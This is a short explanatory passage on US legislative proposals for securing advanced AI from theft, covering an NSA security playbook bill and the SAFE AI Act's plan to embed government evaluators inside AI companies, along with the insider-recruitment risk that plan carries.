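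Congress has not passed a general security requirement for AI developers. A bipartisan bill from June 2025, the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, proposed that the NSA write a playbook for protecting advanced AI from theft by foreign adversaries. The playbook would give companies good advice, but they would not have to follow it. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in the newsletter Transformer in December 2026, described three larger proposals, which would mainly have the government test frontier models and block dangerous ones. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators might notice weak security that the staff had got used to, but they would also add to the number of insiders a foreign intelligence service could try to recruit.
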